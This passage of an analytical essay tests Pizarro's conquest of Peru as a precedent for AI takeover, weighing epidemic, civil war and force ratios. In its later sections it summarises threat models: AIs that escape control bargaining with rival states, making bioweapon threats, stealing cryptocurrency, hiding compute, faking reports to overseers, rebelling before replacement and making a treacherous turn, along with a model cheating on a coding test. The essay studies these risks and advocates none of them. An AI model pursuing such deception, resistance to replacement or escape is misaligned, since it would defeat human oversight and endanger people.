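The claim about Huayna Capac is fairly strong. *Marching to Disaster* (Kiracofe and Marr, 2003) says that in all accounts he died in an epidemic before the succession crisis and the war between his sons. His eldest son, Ninan Cuyochi, died soon after him. The accounts are all second-hand, since Spaniards wrote them down years later from what Andeans told them. The war certainly happened, and it plainly helped Pizarro. *The Inca Civil War Rediscovered* (Kyorlenski, 2023) argues that it opened the way for the invasion by killing huge numbers of people, splitting the empire and making Inca rule look less legitimate.

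It is much less certain that the disease was smallpox. In *Why Blame Smallpox?*, McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez call the evidence for a smallpox epidemic in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". In Mexico, by contrast, many sources describe the first outbreak. The chronicler Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa wrote that Huayna Capac died of fevers, though others said smallpox or measles, which had the same name in Quechua, the Inca language.

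*The Great Andean Epidemic of 1524-5* (Kiracofe and Marr, 2002) traces how a guess that smallpox killed Huayna Capac came to be treated as fact. In 1913 José Toribio Polo called smallpox "probable". In 1951 the medical historian Juan Lastres leaned towards smallpox but thought typhus was also possible. Henry Dobyns in 1963 and Noble David Cook in 1981 then stated that smallpox killed him, citing Lastres as their authority but no new evidence.

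Kiracofe and Marr think the real cause was bartonellosis, a bacterial disease native to the Andes that sand flies spread. It causes fever and severe anaemia, often followed by warts all over the skin. Huayna Capac had been campaigning on the coast of Ecuador, where the disease is still common. Pizarro's own men fell ill with bleeding warts on that coast in 1531, and a Spanish writer called their illness a kind of smallpox, so Spaniards did confuse the two diseases. But many of Huayna Capac's relatives died in Cuzco, some 1,500 km away, before he fell ill, and a disease that passes directly between people explains that more easily. Kiracofe and Marr answer that soldiers rotated home from the coast, that El Niño years let the disease spread into new areas, and that an outbreak struck the valleys near Cuzco in 1998.

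Ancient DNA proves that smallpox reached Inca country, but not that it arrived in the 1520s. In July 2026, Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) announced the first smallpox genomes from the Americas, which researchers recovered from two people buried in northern Chile. The virus came from a European lineage. But the two people lived sometime between 1492 and 1631, according to Archaeology's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came from Europe* (2026), and Discover magazine notes that the first confirmed outbreak in that area dates from 1561.

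The argument about conquest doesn't depend much on the diagnosis, because a civil war that followed a bartonellosis epidemic would have helped Pizarro just as much.

The claim that population loss decided the campaign has the least support. Cieza de León put the deaths in the epidemic at more than 200,000, which would be about 2% of an empire of 8 to 10 million. His figure is unreliable, but there is no better one. In CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, a news report on the Chilean find, Covey cites census data from the 1570s showing that the population fell by about half in about 30 years. Most of that fall came after the conquest, and he blames part of it on forced labour, hunger and Spanish brutality. In 1532, Atahualpa still had tens of thousands of men at Cajamarca.

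### Barnett's objection

In his objection to Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett argued that historians agree disease was the main reason for the conquests, and that technology and strategy had little to do with them. He quoted an estimate that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed to Africa, where many peoples had no better technology than the Inca but had immunity to Old World diseases, and where Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century.

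Kokotajlo replied that even if disease made the opponent 90% weaker, his ratio of 10,000 to 1 would become 1,000 to 1, which he thought almost as striking. He added that about half of any extra warriors might have joined the Spanish side.

Barnett argued that a society which loses 90% of its people becomes much less than a tenth as strong, because its chain of command breaks, the survivors are sick or caring for the sick, and nobody understands what is happening. He thought an Inca expedition could have taken Madrid if 90% of Spaniards had died. Another reader summarized this as a loss of 99.9% or more of a society's power, and Barnett called the summary fair. If the 99.9% figure is right, the calculation becomes 10,000 times 0.001, or 10. That is no more than Kokotajlo expected the conquistadors to manage on paper, so the conquest is no longer surprising.

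The Inca empire could not have lost 99.9% of its ability to coordinate, because Atahualpa's runners still crossed it in days and his subjects carried tonnes of metal to Cajamarca on his orders. Kokotajlo guessed that the death toll before Pizarro arrived was nearer 50%, which would leave odds of 5,000 to 1. He compared this to the Black Death and said he knew of no small bands of adventurers that took over European states after it, though he had not checked.

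Barnett's point about Africa is weak because disease killed Europeans there and, as another reader pointed out, their horses too. Their failure is therefore little evidence of what their weapons could do against healthy opponents. Barnett makes a stronger point when he says that Pizarro met an empire in a civil war, and that a small force might not have beaten a united one. Kokotajlo answered that civil wars are common, which is true, but it limits his claim to divided societies.

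### 168 against how many?

The figure of 10,000 to 1 is itself loose. The odds in Peru depend on who counts as being on each side.

| Who against whom | Numbers | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniards at Cajamarca against the whole empire | 168 and 8–10 million | About 48,000–60,000 to 1 |
| Spaniards at Cajamarca against Atahualpa's army | 168 and 30,000–40,000 | About 180–240 to 1 |
| Spaniards at Cajamarca against the retinue in the square | 168 and 5,000–6,000 | About 30–36 to 1 |
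| Everyone marching to Cuzco against the whole empire | 10,000 and 8–10 million | 800–1,000 to 1 |
| Everyone marching to Cuzco against an army like Atahualpa's | 10,000 and 30,000–40,000 | 3–4 to 1 |

The top row compares soldiers with a population that includes children and farmers, most of whom never fought anyone. It shows how few people ended up ruling how many, a ratio that would be lopsided for any king. The retinue is the right comparison for the ambush itself. Winning at odds of 30 to 1 is still remarkable, but less so because the retinue had come for supper rather than to fight.

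The bottom row is only an illustration, because Atahualpa's army had gone home by then and many of the 10,000 were porters. The Spaniards made up 3% to 5% of the people on that march, close to the 2% Kokotajlo gives for Cortés's army. If Manco Inca brought even a tenth of the men Titu Cusi claimed, he doubled the coalition when he joined it outside Cuzco.

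## How much of the case carries over to AI?

Pizarro's success is a counterexample to the combined-strength view, but it doesn't settle how often weaker forces succeed or whether an AI would be in a position like his.

### From one success to the odds

A base rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Working one out for conquests by small forces would require defining a small force, an attempt and a success, then listing the attempts, including expeditions that failed so early that hardly anyone wrote about them. Kokotajlo has not done this. He guesses that six to a dozen parties starved in the Americas, which, combined with his three successes, would give a success rate of 20% to 33%. If there were sixty failures instead, the rate would be under 5%.

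When he made that guess, Kokotajlo added that he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world, and that some attempts to conquer India had probably failed. A reader of his later posts pointed out that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture, and that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and less in China. Hernando de Soto, who had ridden out to Atahualpa's camp in 1532, took about 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States in 1539. He died there three years later, and the survivors left without conquering anything.

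Pizarro and Cortés may have succeeded partly because each faced an empire with a central ruler he could capture. The modern world has about 200 governments and no ruler over them all, so an AI would gain much less by seizing one leader.

Even a low success rate would be worrying if there were many attempts. If twenty AIs each made an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But the attempts probably wouldn't be independent, because people would react to the first failure.

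### Why would anyone side with an AI?

The Cañari and the Huanca helped the Spaniards for their own reasons. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman used the conquistadors to explain why people might help an AI take over. He said the conquistadors' weapons let them win local battles, so groups that resented the Aztecs joined them, and those allies later lost their own independence too. Shulman thinks human factions pursuing their own interests could do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

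Shulman suggested that if the United States and its allies led in AI, AIs that had escaped control could approach a country that was behind, such as North Korea or Russia. They could offer it the technology to catch up in return for server farms and robots, and point out that another government might accept if it refused. They could also make threats, for instance with a pathogen to which only they had the countermeasure. They might not need many allies if they could make each one much stronger. As a comparison, he cites the American invasions of Iraq, where he recalls casualty ratios of around 100 to 1, largely because American weapons hit their targets.

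Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help AIs build robot armies, though he could imagine an AI getting help by posing as a human group. The Andean lords had better grounds for risking an alliance with Pizarro. They had already lived under one conqueror, the Inca, who left many local lords in place, and they could expect the next one to do the same. No government has that kind of experience with AIs. Still, the Huanca could help Pizarro without trusting him in the long run, as long as they thought staying out would leave them worse off. Shulman's bargain relies on the same fear.

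Timing is a bigger difficulty, because many of the Andean alliances date from early 1533, when Pizarro already held Atahualpa. An AI would probably also need a striking success before people had much reason to join it openly.

### Forewarning

As far as Kokotajlo could find, the Inca knew nothing about the fall of Mexico, and he thinks such ignorance mattered enormously. He thought that if the Aztecs had spent twenty years watching Spain and Hispaniola, Spain's first Caribbean colony, unseen, they would probably have crushed Cortés and much larger invasions after him. By that standard, people today are much better placed than Atahualpa, since they have been discussing AI takeover for decades. Shulman was encouraged that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the danger.

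Kokotajlo drew a similar lesson from Japan, which faced Western warships in the 1850s. He thinks the technological gap was at least as large as in Peru, but that Japan kept its independence because it was not at a disadvantage in experience, and therefore not in cunning. He also wrote, wrongly, that Japan modernised without a change of regime; rebels overthrew the shogun's government in 1868. Japan also did not face an attempt at conquest like Pizarro's, because the American fleet that arrived in 1853 wanted a treaty.

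China doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had plenty of experience. It had traded with Europeans for centuries and lost a war to Britain in 1842. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Japan modernised its state while China under the Qing dynasty failed to. Two of their factors are whether leaders were willing to adopt what worked elsewhere and whether the elite held together. A warning doesn't help much if the people who receive it can't agree to act on it.

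Governments could easily dismiss a warning about AI. Shulman worries that they will listen to whichever expert suits them. An official who cares only about staying ahead of a rival country might promote Yann LeCun, one of the field's founders, who dismisses the danger. The warning is also less concrete than the one Kokotajlo imagined for the Aztecs, who would have watched the Spaniards conquer islands. And AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including what people have written about stopping them, whereas Pizarro had a few young interpreters.

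### Would rivalry among AIs protect people?

The Spaniards in Peru fought each other for years, with Andeans on both sides, and Spain still kept control. In April 2025, Patel made a similar argument to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy. Erdil doubted that AIs would act together as a class, and asked why young people don't coordinate against everyone else. Patel replied that Cortés had to break off his conquest to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, but still defeated the Aztecs. He added that AIs are often copies of each other and may find it easier to deal with one another than with people.

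Erdil granted that this was possible but doubted it, mainly because the AIs of the time showed no sign of wanting to take over. Patel replied by citing an OpenAI paper in which a model planned, in its written reasoning, how to cheat on a coding problem. Such cheating is far less serious than conquest, but it is some evidence against assuming that AIs will behave well.

Kokotajlo expects competing AIs to exclude people from whatever deal they reach. He compares them with the European powers, which fought each other constantly and still divided up much of the world. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, similarly argued in 2022 that a balance of power among companies and governments with AIs won't help if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to work together.

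Shulman sees more of a problem for the AIs. Factions that coordinate badly could ruin each other while bystanders gain. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it may also choose to rebel before it is ready. A failed early rebellion would give people a warning that Atahualpa never got.

Quarrels among the Spanish didn't save the Inca, because no Spanish faction wanted to give the country back. Pizarro and Almagro both claimed Cuzco in the crown's name. Rival AIs may have no such common interest. If some of them reliably did what their owners wanted, they would be fighting to keep people in charge, which has no parallel in the conquest of Peru. How well the precedent applies therefore depends a lot on whether the AIs share a goal that people oppose, or would at least rather side with each other than with us.

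### Reinforcements

Pizarro had a royal licence, ships, and 150 more men on the way while he held Atahualpa. Kokotajlo thinks this backing was valuable partly as a bluff. All three conquerors he discusses gained by claiming to represent a powerful state that would soon send more men, even though the men sent after Cortés were coming to arrest him. Kokotajlo suggests an AI might try something similar by telling people that every later AI will give them the same advice. They would then have to accept its recommendations or stop using AI altogether.

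An AI would also need supplies. Shulman suggests that it could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and use the money to hire people who don't know who they are working for. He admits that a few tens of billions of stolen dollars would not be enough to build a national army.

An AI's reinforcements could be copies of itself, but copies need chips to run on. Shulman gives the example of a very large model that takes up 80 terabytes. Running it would take about 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. Anyone can store such a model cheaply on hard disks, but hiding the machines that run it would be harder. Smaller versions would need fewer chips and could still do specialised jobs such as controlling a weapon.

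Even if Atahualpa had killed every Spaniard in Cajamarca, Spain could have sent more, and he had no way to reach Spain. An AI trying to take over the whole world would have no homeland outside it, so its chips, power and factories would all be in places that people controlled, at least at first.

### The off switch

People also build the machines that AIs run on and can turn them off, a power the Andeans never had over Spain. Shulman calls the position of AIs plotting a takeover "astonishingly difficult". Training pushes them to do well on anything people can check, and people could ask them for good plans to suppress a robot rebellion. No human conspirators have faced that kind of pressure. The biggest server farms are few and easy to find, which makes AIs most vulnerable early on.

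For that reason Shulman expects a takeover to begin in secret, if possible. AIs that had hacked the servers they ran on could report that all was well while people kept building them more computers and robots. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or five, based on how AIs are trained and controlled rather than on how often conquests succeed.

Karnofsky agrees that an off switch would make things harder for the AIs, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. Human allies could rent servers for the AIs, or the AIs could fake their work on a company's computers while using the machines for something else. Later the AIs might have weapons that made people afraid to attack. Shulman thinks a bioweapon could deter them, because a government might not dare to destroy the server farms if the AIs could kill most of its citizens in return.

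Each of these plans requires the AIs to get a lot done before anyone stops them. Pizarro did too, and Atahualpa could have stopped him in the mountain passes but didn't think he was dangerous. The analogy holds up fairly well here, since people who could stop something may not do so if they think it is harmless or hope to profit from it.

### A small force or a very large one?

In a 2020 post, Kokotajlo imagined a small AI, perhaps one that had hacked its way out of training. Karnofsky made almost the reverse argument in 2022. He assumed AIs no more capable than skilled people and asked how many there would be. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run many copies. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that they could run several hundred million for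 a year, in an example where the AI is trained around 2036.

Karnofsky's AI copies would number more than 100 times the people in the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. People of working age would outnumber the AIs by only 10 or 20 to 1, compared with about 50,000 Andeans for each of Pizarro's men. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. They don't need to win as a small force, so Karnofsky's argument could succeed even if the combined-strength view were right. His numbers depend on a particular forecast of what training will cost, and they assume that the copies would all work together.

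*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, also has the AIs become numerous and powerful before they take over. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo described companies automating their own programming first. In the scenario, China then steals a powerful model from an American company, which intensifies the race between the two countries. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that such a theft was "quite plausible", since this sort of espionage happens all the time.

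According to the summary of Rodriguez's interview, Kokotajlo thinks that a lack of robots and infrastructure would at first hold back AIs as capable as people, but that a very rapid transformation of the economy would supply both. In the version of the story where nobody slows down, people trust the AIs and give them the robots and infrastructure. The rivalry between America and China helps the AIs much as the war between Atahualpa and Huascar helped Pizarro, but the AIs are already inside both countries.

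Present AI systems are much more like insiders than a landing party. People use them at work every day, and companies run them in teams of agents with access to their code and files. An AI that wanted power would start from that position.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that AIs that develop within the economy would have less reason to overthrow it. Erdil argues that they would depend on its rules for their own dealings, and that if they already earned nearly all the income, they would gain little by taking the rest. The United States could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't. Besiroglu adds that war is wasteful, so the two sides would do better to negotiate.

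Patel answered that the East India Company could also have gone on trading with India's rulers, but took over instead. He also pointed out that a settlement can be better than fighting and still be a disaster, as it was for China after the Opium Wars. If people gave up control without fighting because they expected to lose a war, it would still be a takeover against their will.

The East India Company may be a better precedent than Pizarro for AIs that people invite in. It had traded in India for about a century and a half when it sent Robert Clive to Bengal with orders to stay out of local politics. Clive won over the commander of the ruler's army and defeated the ruler at Plassey in 1757. Within ten years, the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. But it also had a home country and an army of its own, so it is no better than Pizarro as a guide to what a force without either could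 do.

Kokotajlo also sees the conquistadors as precedents for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it can win. Pizarro professed friendship until the ambush was ready. This comparison doesn't depend on the size of the force.
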